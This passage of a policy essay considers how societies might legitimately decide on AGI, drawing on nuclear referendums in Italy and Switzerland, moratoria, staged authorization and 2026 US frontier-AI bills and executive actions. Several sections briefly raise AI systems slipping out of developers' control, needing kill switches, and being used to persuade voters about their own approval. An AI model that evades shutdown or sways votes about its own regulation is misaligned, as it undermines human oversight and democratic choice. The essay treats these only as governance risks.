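People may also choose a procedure for the result they expect from it. In *Parliament, People or Technocrats?* (2022), Liam Beiser-McGrath and colleagues used survey experiments in Germany, Switzerland and the United States to study whom people want to make decisions. Respondents' answers depended partly on how close their own views were to those of experts and of the public. Someone who learns that most experts share their opinion of AGI may therefore want experts to decide. This is another reason to settle the procedure before anyone knows which side it will favour.

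### An AI tool tested on losers

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help the losing side accept a decision. They had 181 people in the United States vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and told every participant that each decision had gone against them.

About half of the participants first explored a map of other people, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Clicking on someone played recordings of that person talking about the experiences behind their views. Separately, an AI had interviewed about half of the participants for 45 minutes.

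Among people who had not been interviewed, the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Support for the policies hardly changed. Some of the gain may have come from getting more information of any kind, since the comparison group saw little more than the result.

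The interview made people feel more heard, but it also reduced the map's effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. If they are right, asking people for their views at length can make a defeat harder to accept. One participant took a favorable result as evidence of having been heard: "When it went my way... they must have listened."

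The experiment also shows why acceptance is a poor test of whether a decision was rightful. The researchers invented the results and chose which people to put on the map so that their average support matched. Some participants correctly suspected that the percentages "were not real", but hearing their own recording, which was genuine, reassured at least one of them. This was a reasonable way to run an experiment in which everybody had to lose, but a government could use the same method to win trust in a rigged decision. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, warn against using AI summaries of public opinion to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes afterwards.

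### Reasons for the people who lost

One of Fulay's participants objected to the explanation that a proposal had passed because most people supported it: "That's not a reason." A designer can respond to this complaint by having decision-makers explain their decisions. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that decision-makers who meet behind closed doors can make their decisions considerably more acceptable by giving careful reasons afterwards. Esaiasson's work on how politicians respond to the public found that listening and explaining helped more than following majority opinion, although losers were reluctant to believe that anyone had listened. In a Finnish experiment about euthanasia, however, giving reasons did not make the decision seem more legitimate.

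Because some of the evidence about AGI would be secret, decision-makers might be tempted to meet in private and explain their decision afterward. The explanation might satisfy the losing side, but it would fail Buchanan and Keohane's standard because outsiders could not check it. Whoever designs the procedure should therefore publish as much of the evidence as is safe, even if a well-written summary would win just as much acceptance.

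If a society votes separately on each step towards AGI, a minority that loses every time may stop regarding the votes as fair, even if they are. In an Irish survey experiment, each further referendum defeat reduced people's acceptance of the decision, and three defeats lowered their opinion of the political system as a whole.

### When the losers fear for their lives

None of these experiments asked people to accept a decision that they believed could kill them. The Swedish pupils risked losing a party or a donation, and most of the other participants were imagining the decision. In *How a direct vote and public deliberation contribute to the legitimacy of political decisions*, Šerek, Mužík and colleagues (2021) gave 220 people scenarios that varied in how threatening the topic was. Direct voting and public deliberation both increased perceived legitimacy overall, but the participants were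 only reading about a threat, which is very different from facing one.

Earlier research suggests that procedures may help less when the stakes are high. Esaiasson and colleagues cite experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which the procedure made no difference when the issue was important to people. They also cite the psychologist Linda Skitka, who argues that fairness matters little to people with a strong moral conviction about the result. Many opponents of AGI have such a conviction, and so might a patient who expects to die without it. Esaiasson and colleagues point out that fair procedures may still build trust in the authorities over many years. But a government that starts using them only when the vote on AGI approaches will have little time to build that trust.

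How much consent a decision needs also depends on which side lost. A ban can fail if a single capable developer defies it (the unilateralist's curse), so it would need inspections even if almost everyone on the losing side accepted it. A decision to build AGI could survive much wider opposition, because a company could keep training its model while opponents protested or went on strike. That would make them easier to ignore than opponents of a ban, even if they were right about the danger.

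## Reviewing and reversing the decision

Supporters of a technology who lose a vote can try again later, but opponents may be unable to undo a decision to build it. This asymmetry is a good reason to treat the two decisions differently, though a decision to forgo a technology can also be slow to reverse. Voters in Italy and Switzerland turned against new nuclear plants, and in 2026 both parliaments voted to allow them again. As in Sweden, permission could be restored much faster than reactors could be built.

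### Italy, 1987 to 2026

Italy had three nuclear plants by 1964 and a fourth from 1978. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power. This kind of referendum can only repeal a law or part of one, so nobody could ask whether the country should keep its reactors. Voters abolished a government committee's power to choose plant sites when the regions failed to (80.6% in favour), payments to towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants (79.7%), and the right of the state electricity company, Enel, to join nuclear projects abroad (71.9%). Turnout was 65%.

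None of this required any reactor to close. The government still treated the vote as a rejection of nuclear power, abandoned a nearly finished plant at Montalto di Castro, and had shut the last reactors by 1990. It probably judged public opinion correctly, but a later government could point out that Italians had never voted to ban nuclear power.

Silvio Berlusconi's government, elected in 2008, called Italy's nuclear phase-out a terrible mistake and planned as many as ten reactors. Ten regions challenged its nuclear law in the Constitutional Court and lost. Opponents then won the right to a referendum on repealing the law, and the Fukushima accident happened three months before the vote. The government suspended its plans for a year and repealed much of the law. Berlusconi said openly that the pause would give public opinion time to calm down. The court that supervises referendums ruled that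 Italians should still vote on what remained of the law.

The result would count only if more than half of eligible voters took part. No Italian referendum to repeal a law had reached that turnout since 1995, and Berlusconi said he would stay at home. On 12 and 13 June 2011 turnout reached 54.8%, and 94% voted against the nuclear plans. Those votes came from about half of the electorate, a higher share than in any of the votes in Austria, Taiwan or Kazakhstan. Some people turned out for the other questions on the same ballot, which covered water services and a law that let ministers postpone their own trials.

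Parliament reversed course without another referendum. The Chamber of Deputies passed a new nuclear bill in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate approved it in September by 81 to 51, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). The law gives the government twelve months to write the detailed rules, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). It does not permit any particular plant or choose any site. The environment minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, promised the rules by the end of the year and suggested that the first plants might run in 2033 or 2034, which would end at least 43 years without nuclear power in Italy.

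A country that forgoes a technology for decades still has the right to build it later, but may lose much of its ability to do so. Italy was one of the earliest countries to use nuclear power, and much of the work of restarting is rebuilding what it gave up. The government has to set up a nuclear safety authority and develop new skills. It also still needs a national store for its old radioactive waste, because no suitable place has agreed to host one. Italy may restart with a foreign design, as the French company Nuward and its partners want to deploy a small reactor there by 2035. Italy has kept some capability, however, and its engineering firm Ansaldo is one of those partners.

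### Switzerland keeps voting

Swiss voters have had more chances to change their minds. The table lists the main national votes on nuclear power since Chernobyl.

| Year | Proposal | Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | No new plants for ten years | 54.5% | Passed |
| 1990 | Phase out existing plants | 47.1% | Failed |
| 2003 | Ten more years without new plants | 41.6% | Failed |
| 2003 | Phase out existing plants | 33.7% | Failed |
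| 2016 | Close each reactor after 45 years | 45.8% | Failed |
| 2017 | Energy law that included a ban on new plants | 58.2% | Passed |

Switzerland's 1990 moratorium on new nuclear plants worked as a temporary ban should. It expired after ten years, and voters rejected a proposal by opponents of nuclear power to extend it for another ten. In 2008 electricity companies applied to build three new plants. The Fukushima accident ended those plans, and the government decided to phase out nuclear power.

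Swiss voters twice agreed not to build more reactors but never agreed to set a closing date for existing ones. A proposal they rejected in 2016 would have closed three of the country's five reactors the following year. Voters find it much easier to forgo a power station that doesn't exist than to close one that already heats people's homes, even if they think the two are equally dangerous.

Switzerland's ban on new nuclear plants took effect in 2018. In 2024 campaigners submitted a popular initiative called "Stop the Blackout", and parliament responded in June 2026 by passing a law to lift the ban. Euronews' *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants* (2026) reports that the energy minister, Albert Rösti, wanted to keep the nuclear option open. This is the option value argument against a ban, which holds that forbidding construction closes off a choice,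 at least while the ban lasts.

In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures can force a vote on a new law. The Federal Chancellery counted 78,922 valid ones against the law lifting the ban on new nuclear plants, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull'energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026), and the government set the vote for 28 February 2027. An online poll in September 2024, long before the campaign, found 53% in favour of lifting the ban. The Centre party was divided but has since decided to recommend a no, as Südostschweiz's *Die Mitte will keine neuen Atomkraftwerke zulassen* reports.

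A yes vote could restore the legal right to build nuclear plants long before anyone wants to pay for one. The electricity company BKW belongs to the alliance campaigning to lift the ban, but its own head of production has called new plants "not realistic" under present conditions, according to Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), a statement by the opposing campaign. She put the cost near the upper end of estimates that run from 10 to 40 billion francs. BKW's position is consistent, because a company can want permission it does not expect to use soon.

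### When may a parliament undo a vote?

Opponents of the Swiss law say parliament ignored the will of the people, who had chosen renewable energy in 2017, 2023 and 2024. Only the 2017 law banned new reactors, and it also supported renewable energy, so voters who wanted more solar panels had to accept the ban. The 2027 vote is about the ban alone, so it will be better evidence of what the Swiss think of new reactors than the 2017 vote was.

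Countries and states have given very different answers to the general question:

| Place | What the legislature may do after a popular vote |
|---|---|
| California | It cannot change a law that voters initiated without asking them again, unless that law allows it |
| Switzerland | It can change an ordinary law, but a petition can force a new vote |
| Italy | It can legislate again once circumstances have changed |
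| Montana | It can repeal a law that voters initiated |

In 1978, Montana voters passed a law that required their approval for any nuclear plant in the state. The legislature repealed the law in 2021 without a public vote.

Italy's rule comes from a dispute over another question on the 2011 ballot. Voters repealed rules on privatising local services, and about two months later the government brought in very similar ones. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck these down. It held that lawmakers could not restore what voters had just repealed when neither the political situation nor the facts had changed enough to justify it.

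The 2026 nuclear law looks acceptable by that test. Italians had elected three new parliaments since 2011, small reactors had become a serious proposal, and worries about climate change and imported gas had grown. The youngest people who voted in 1987 are now about 57, and it would be odd to let them bind everyone younger permanently. Pichetto Fratin also said in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ddl nucleare* that the government had kept a promise. But an election is a weak substitute for a referendum, because people choose a government for many reasons.

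Italian opponents of nuclear power have less satisfactory options. Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a former environment minister, called for a new referendum in Italpress' *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare* (2026). Half a million signatures can trigger one, but at least half the electorate must then vote for the result to be valid, a requirement Switzerland does not have. In June 2025, only about 30% voted in referendums on employment law and citizenship. Parliament can reverse a popular vote with an ordinary majority, while voters who want to restore it must meet a quorum that their opponents can help defeat by staying at home.

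The Swiss arrangement seems the best of the four for most decisions. Parliament can correct an old vote without waiting for a referendum, and a petition signed by fewer than 1% of voters can bring the question back to the public. Requiring a popular vote for every change would leave small mistakes in place for years, because governments avoid campaigns they might lose. But the case for a compulsory vote is stronger if the change would permit something irreversible, because a petition that succeeds after the act can't undo it.

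### Bans that end and bans that don't

The simplest way to make a legislature reconsider a ban is to give the ban an expiry date, so that it ends unless the legislature renews it. This helps people who fear that a ban will outlive its reasons, but it shifts the procedural advantage from the ban's supporters to its opponents. Where a law needs the approval of two chambers, either chamber can end an expiring ban by refusing to renew it, whereas a permanent ban stays in force until both agree to repeal it.

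A scheduled review leaves the ban in place but requires people to discuss it. The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years. The conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed conclusion, and the treaty stayed in force. A review is more useful if it must end in a recorded vote, because otherwise politicians can discuss the question indefinitely without taking responsibility for an answer.

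Lawmakers can also name the condition that would end the ban. In 1976 California forbade new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. This condition is much clearer than "broad societal consensus", and the law required a state commission to judge whether it had been met. Nearly fifty years later the condition was still unmet because the federal government had failed to open a permanent waste store, which shows that even a clear condition can depend on a body that has no reason to fulfil it.

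### Five years that became twenty-five

Switzerland's ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially began with an expiry date. In November 2005, 55.7% of voters approved a five-year moratorium, which still allowed scientists to run field trials. The plan matched the argument for waiting almost exactly, since the country would learn more and then decide.

A national research programme ran during the moratorium and reported in 2012 that it had found no evidence of harm to health or the environment from the genetically modified crops it had examined. Parliament, which had already extended the moratorium in 2010, extended it again that year despite the finding, and later did so for the periods after 2017, 2021 and 2025. The ban was originally set for five years and now runs until the end of 2030, for a total of twenty-five years.

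This does not prove that the extensions were wrong. Many Swiss farmers thought they could charge more for food advertised as free of genetic modification, and many shoppers did not want genetically modified food. Those are legitimate reasons, but they differ from uncertainty about safety, and more safety research would not resolve them. If the real reason for a ban is commercial or moral, lawmakers should say so when they renew it. Otherwise scientists will keep studying safety even though their findings no longer affect the decision.

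Two differences may help explain why the crop moratorium lasted when the nuclear moratorium had expired on time. First, campaigners who wanted to prolong the nuclear moratorium put a new proposal to the voters and lost, whereas parliament could prolong the crop moratorium by ordinary law, and nobody forced a referendum. Second, electricity companies wanted the option of new reactors, but few Swiss farmers were impatient to plant modified maize. An expiry date has little effect when hardly anyone will oppose an extension, and a long ban may keep away the businesses that would have opposed one.

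The scope of the ban also changed. Most voters in 2005 would have been thinking of crops with genes from other species. Parliament later applied the moratorium to plants made with newer gene-editing methods, which can produce small changes like those that occur naturally. In extending the moratorium, Parliament was therefore also deciding about a technology that the original voters had never considered. Legislators who renew a ban should reconsider what it covers as well as how long it lasts.

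### Locking a decision in

Writing a decision into the constitution, which lawyers call entrenchment, can protect it from the next majority. Austria's nuclear ban is an example. Entrenchment can stop a government from abandoning a ban during a brief panic about falling behind other countries, but it also makes a decision to forgo a technology harder to reverse.

Legislators could entrench the procedure for deciding without entrenching the decision itself. A constitution might require a popular vote before anyone builds a certain technology, and let future voters approve it by an ordinary majority. Montana had such a rule, but only as an ordinary law, which the legislature could repeal. Putting it in the constitution would have protected the voters' right to decide. Entrenching the procedure is easier to defend to future generations than entrenching the decision, since it preserves their choice.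 The technology still needs a careful definition, because a mistake in a constitution is hard to correct.

### Permission in stages

Permission can have an expiry date, just as a ban can. Britain's law providing for military discipline has worked this way for centuries, lapsing unless Parliament renews it. If permission to build a dangerous technology worked the same way, it would end unless it was renewed.

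Staged authorization divides the decision to build into steps, and each approval covers only the next step. Drug companies already work this way, testing a new drug on a few people before they test it on thousands and apply to sell it. Each stage provides evidence for the next decision, and a mistake discovered early does limited damage. Both advantages disappear if a stage can't be stopped once it has begun.

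If voters lifted Switzerland's nuclear ban, the country would have a form of staged authorization. A company would first need a general licence for a particular site, which parliament must approve and voters can challenge by petition. It would then need separate licences from the energy ministry to build and operate the plant. In World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026), supporters stress that lifting the ban would only allow projects to be proposed, without changing people's rights to take part.

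The February vote would not itself authorize a reactor, but voters' formal power ends at the general licence, before the company has spent most of the money and before anyone has seen how well it builds. Officials make the later decisions. The final licence has no time limit, so a Swiss reactor may run for as long as it is safe.

### When stopping becomes expensive

Reviewers can be right to continue a project that should never have been approved. Suppose a project will cost 10 billion francs and produce benefits worth 6 billion. Once the builders have spent 5 billion, finishing costs another 5 billion and still produces benefits worth 6 billion, so a reviewer who sensibly ignores the money already spent should let them continue. The same is true at any review once they have spent more than 4 billion.

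This problem is more serious than the sunk cost fallacy, because teaching reviewers to reason better will not solve it. A builder who expects a refusal has a reason to ask first for something small. The first approval should therefore cover the estimated cost and purpose of the entire project, and the authority should limit spending until the main decision. Governments can still refuse a project after most of the money has been spent, but this is an expensive way to preserve the choice. Italy gave up the Montalto di Castro nuclear plant when it was almost complete, and Austria gave up a finished reactor.

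Growing dependence is harder to deal with. Suppose that stopping a technology would do society 5 units of harm in its first year of use, and that this figure doubles every year as organisations dismiss the people who used to do the work. If the expected harm from continuing is 30 units, stopping is justified in the third year, when it would do 20 units of harm. In the fourth year it would do 40, so reviewers applying the same standards to the same evidence would allow the technology to continue. By the seventh year, the expected harm from continuing would have to exceed 320 units to justify stopping.

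Swiss voters' reluctance to close working reactors fits this pattern. Other power plants can replace a reactor's electricity, but if AI had taken over work in hospitals, courts and tax offices, there might be nobody left who could do it. An authority could limit how much of a vital service depends on one system, and require the organisations that use it to keep trained staff and practise working without it. A tax office could switch off its AI to check that it can still operate, much as a hospital tests its emergency generator.

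These precautions cost money, and every organisation will be tempted to drop them after a few quiet years. Failing the test is a reason to halt further expansion, even if the technology has caused no harm, because nobody could carry out a refusal if the next review ended in one.

Some steps, such as publishing a model for anyone to copy, cannot be made reversible. Staged authorization helps only before such a step, and approval for the step has to meet the standard for an irreversible decision, however well the earlier stages went. Staged authorization also depends on putting the boundaries between stages in the right places. If a system becomes dangerous during a stage that everyone considered safe, the next scheduled vote will come too late.

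## Designing a procedure for AGI

American companies build many of the leading AI models, and nobody in the United States has scheduled a vote on AGI. As of December 2026, the companies decide what to train and release, under voluntary promises and a government review whose rules the public has not seen.

### Who authorizes frontier AI now

Each developer of frontier AI (the most capable current models) judges by its own rules whether a model is safe enough. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws help outsiders judge a developer's decision, but the developer still makes it.

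On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.) *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

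The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Because a company may ignore the auditor it hires, the audit serves as advice rather than authorization. The Accord is at L0 on the Democracy Levels scale because it involves no democratic process.

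The government's early access to new models has had more force. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls this licensing in practice and notes that outsiders cannot tell which models the unpublished framework covers.

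The episode proves that an American government can stop a release within days, but it is much weaker evidence that the government has a right to do so. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework. Under the Kalkar doctrine, a legislature would have to make such an important decision itself. German law does not bind Washington, but the doctrine's rationale, that voters cannot hold anyone responsible for a rule they are not allowed to read, applies there too.

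### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table relies on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The last row is an inference from the powers it describes.

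| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests a model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What the government controls | Models it finds dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Every release of an advanced model | Internal use, release and the pace of development |
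| If officials do nothing | The company may release | The company may not release | The company may release if the model meets the standards |

The default outcome when evaluators reach no decision matters as much as the power to block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposed federal framework, which would require evaluation before release but let a developer proceed if the evaluators missed their deadline. A government could then approve every model by understaffing the evaluators. Under the MONITOR Act, understaffing would block every model, which is safer but would let officials forbid AI without admitting it.

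A rule about release also comes late, because a company could train a system far more capable than its predecessors and use it internally, perhaps to design the next one, before asking to sell it. Only the SAFE AI Act clearly deals with this. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

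A procedure for AGI needs to measure danger on a finer scale than Congress has used so far. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), since revised, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangerous acts. That is a sensible trigger for reporting, but it puts an explosion at a chemical plant in the same category as human extinction. A society might accept a small chance of such an explosion but would never accept the same chance of extinction.

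None of the bills provides for a decision on whether the country wants AGI. They would authorize systems one at a time, however capable, provided each passed its tests. The Kalkar ruling suggests that a court might later treat such a law as permission for AGI. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence to the licensing law stating that it does not authorize AGI and that doing so would require a separate vote.

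### Forty towns and one question

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on data centres, which house the computers used for AI. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centres in various ways, and Bloomberg found only one town that voted in favour of them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes both reports.

These votes took several forms. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, caps on megawatts, zoning referendums, voter-approval requirements and advisory questions. A ban or a zoning vote can bind a town, so some of these measures settled whether a company could build on a particular site, but the company remained free to build in the next county.

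The campaigns were mostly about issues other than AGI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces the results to anger about utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control. Residents have a strong claim to decide these issues because they pay the bills and breathe the air. By the same reasoning, the one town that voted yes could not accept the risks of AGI on everyone else's behalf.

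### How AGI differs from a reactor or a clone

Copies of an AI model can run in many data centres at once, whereas a reactor stands in one place and an inspector can order it shut. Supporters of a proposed "kill switch" law say that no existing law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that has slipped out of control (quoted in Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company loses control of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once it publishes them. Publishing the weights therefore needs its own authorization, separate from permission to train the model or sell access to it.

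There is also no agreed test for when AGI has arrived, whereas it is clear when a reactor starts or a child is born. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, notes that officials sort nuclear sites into hazard categories with required safeguards, but that AI has no common scale. It calls for federal agencies to publish one within six months. Even a rough scale would help, because voters could then decide about the next level rather than about "AGI", a term people define differently.

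Many of the reactors in earlier sections belonged to state-owned companies, so governments could cancel them as owners. Private investors own the leading AI companies, which could challenge a cancellation in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises building the constitutional protections for speech into any system that licenses them. The companies also help to write the rules. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), would arguably have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Congress should hear from the companies because they know a lot that lawmakers need, but it shouldn't let them draft the conditions they must meet to get permission.

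Competition between countries is another difference. Austria's decision not to start its reactor did not give Germany a reason to build one faster. An AI company that pauses may lose customers, and its government may fear losing a military advantage. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, have asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. That suggests many people developing AI would like to slow down together, though it is unclear what they would do if a rival refused.

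Finally, most of the evidence is private. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups say that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. Reactor operators kept secrets too, but outside engineers understood how a reactor worked. An outsider who has never tested an AI model may be unable to estimate its abilities.

### When the product joins the campaign

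Like a nuclear company, an AI company can pay for advertisements, but it could also use the system it wants approved to write them and to answer voters' questions about whether to approve it.

David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes how AI could change each stage of a referendum. A model can draft the law, find the people most likely to sign a petition, and write a different argument for every voter. If signatures become easy to collect, meeting a requirement such as Taiwan's 1.5% no longer shows that many people care about the question. And if each voter sees a private argument, opponents cannot rebut it because they haven't seen it.

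Altman, a political scientist in Chile, bases much of his case on an imagined vote in 2029. Two of the real votes he compares it to, Britain's on leaving the EU and Chile's on a new constitution in 2022, took place before ChatGPT was released. He is more convincing about how AI could distort a referendum than about how much it has already done so.

Unintentional chatbot errors could matter as much as propaganda. Suppose 40% of voters ask a chatbot about the ballot question, and a wrong answer moves one in twenty of them from no to yes. That is 2% of all voters, enough to change the gap between yes and no by 4 percentage points. In Austria's 1978 referendum, the gap was less than one point. When millions of people make their own mistakes, many cancel out, but a few models answer almost everyone who asks a chatbot, so an error in one of them pushes many votes in the same direction.

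Altman would require watermarks on AI-generated political content, though he grants that AI can remove them. He would also require a cooling-off period between when a proposal qualifies and when it is voted on. A vote on AGI needs a further precaution because AI companies have a stake in the result. The election authority could ask every major chatbot the same questions about the ballot each day and publish the answers, so that both sides could find errors and demand corrections. These checks would still miss messages tailored to one person. The expert commission and the assembly should also be able to work without the models they are judging, and a person should check any summary a model writes of the evidence about its own safety.

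### The timing

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 less than three months later. One release every four months is therefore a rough estimate for one company. Because several companies are competing, the public sees new models more often.

The next table compares earlier procedures with this interval. The last column assumes that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which is the estimate underlying the draft superintelligence treaty.

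| Procedure | Time taken | Releases by one company meanwhile | Computing needed at the end for the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's ethics commission | 8 weeks | 0 or 1 | 85% |
| Shin-Kori deliberative poll | 3 months | 0 or 1 | 76% |
| Cambridge, from moratorium to ordinance | 7 months | 1 or 2 | 53% |
| Ireland, from the assembly's first meeting to the vote | about 18 months | 4 or 5 | 19% |
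| European cloning protocol, from Dolly to entry into force | 4 years | 12 | 1% |

A commission can report on a model before its successor appears, but an Irish-style process is too slow for that, as is a law that takes 18 months to come into force. By the time voters decided, the system they were asked about would be four or five releases out of date. A limit on computing set at the start of the process would by then allow a system that would originally have needed about five times that limit.

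Speeding up the assembly would help only a little, because even a perfect three-month process followed by a treaty takes years. The procedure therefore also needs a way to keep the decision open until the slower steps are finished. Cambridge used a moratorium for this in 1976, and Sweden used one for finished reactors.

### One possible sequence

Here is one way to combine the procedures, using the United States as an example. The decision is about the next step that would be hard to reverse. Suppose that step is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human approval.

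| Step and body | Question | Default | Threshold | Time | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim limit: Congress | Should companies hold off until the final vote? | Without a law, they may proceed | Majority in each house; in practice 60 senators | 3 months | Exemptions multiply, or training moves abroad |
| Risk report: independent commission with access to the companies' tests | How likely is each serious harm, and why do experts disagree? | The limit stays, and the assembly gets the evidence collected so far | No vote; each member gives an estimate | 3 months | Companies withhold tests, or the report hides dissent |
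| Acceptable risk: assembly of 500 residents chosen by lot | How much risk is worth taking, and for what? | The limit stays, and Congress sees how the members split | 55% for a clear recommendation | 6 months | One side drops out, or members agree only on slogans |
| Decision: Congress, or the voters in countries with national referendums | May companies take this step, on these conditions? | The limit stays | Simple majority; a yes needs a second one after the next election | 3 months to the first vote, a year more to the second | Leaders postpone the vote, or the campaign is about something else |
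| Treaty with review dates: governments, then their parliaments | What will bind every country, and until when? | National limits stay | The United States, China and a fixed number of others ratify | 2 years or more | A member refuses inspectors or breaks the limit |

The interim limit should forbid fully automated research and cap the growth of capabilities, as the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI do. People could keep using existing models, and safety research would continue. The law should also set dates for the later steps and guarantee that the decision reaches a recorded vote by simple majority. Otherwise, opponents of AGI could keep the limit forever by never scheduling the vote. Congress has bound itself in a similar way for trade agreements.

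The assembly's threshold of 55% allows for the margin of error, which is about 4.4 points with 500 members.

The order of the middle steps matters. If assembly members know that experts put the risk at 2%, those who want AGI will accept a ceiling of 3% and those who don't will insist on 1%. The commission could publish its evidence but seal its members' final estimates until the assembly has set a ceiling and chosen how to combine the estimates. Some experts have already stated their numbers publicly, so the seal would be imperfect, but it would still make it harder to pick a ceiling that guarantees a preferred result.

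Negotiators should start on the treaty while Congress is still debating the interim limit. The treaty comes last in the table only because a parliament should know what its country wants before ratifying it.

### If the answer is yes

Suppose the work begins in January 2027 and every step stays on schedule. The limit becomes law in March, the commission reports in June, and the assembly finishes in December. Its members will accept up to a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, based on the ordinary average of the commission's estimates, provided that outside inspectors can stop the research at any time. The commission then unseals its estimates, which average one in 5,000.

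Congress votes yes in March 2028. Voters elect a new House and a third of the Senate that November, and the new Congress votes yes again in March 2029. The process has taken 27 months, or almost seven release intervals.

Even then the companies could not start, because Americans are about 4% of humanity. The treaty's members would also have to ratify the step, and the draft superintelligence agreement's quick procedure would apply only to tightening the rules. If the talks failed, Congress could still go ahead alone. It would then impose a risk on people who had refused it or had never been asked, and a recorded vote should at least make its members acknowledge that.

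Under staged authorization, approval would also be limited to one generation of systems and would expire after perhaps two years. Publishing the weights would require another decision.

### If the answer is no

Suppose that nine of the commission's ten members put the risk at one in 10,000 and the tenth puts it at one in 20. The average is about one in 200, five times the assembly's ceiling. The median, one in 10,000, would have been well below the ceiling. A single pessimist has almost decided the matter, but only because the assembly chose to use the average, before anyone knew whom that choice would favour. Congress can still disagree with the tenth expert if it gives its reasons.

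Congress votes no in March 2028, after 15 months. The limit stays, and Congress holds a recorded vote on it every three years. Meanwhile the government pays for research on reducing the danger. At each review, Congress should hear from people who would benefit from AGI, such as patients, as well as those who fear it, and should check that the ban hasn't been extended to harmless systems.

The treaty would be needed sooner if the country decided to forgo AGI than if it decided to build it, because an American ban might just move the research abroad. If inspectors found that a rival country had broken the treaty's limit, Congress should have to vote within 30 days on how to respond. The breach would not automatically lift the American ban, because then the least careful government would be deciding for everyone.

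### Objections

People who think the sequence is too slow can estimate how many deaths the delay would allow. If AGI would otherwise arrive at once and prevent six million deaths a year, as in the earlier example, a delay of 27 months would allow 13.5 million deaths. But there are about 8.3 billion people, so the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.16 percentage points. Most people who disagree about AGI differ by far more than that in their estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks AGI is almost certainly safe, or that 27 months would teach us nothing, should reject the sequence.

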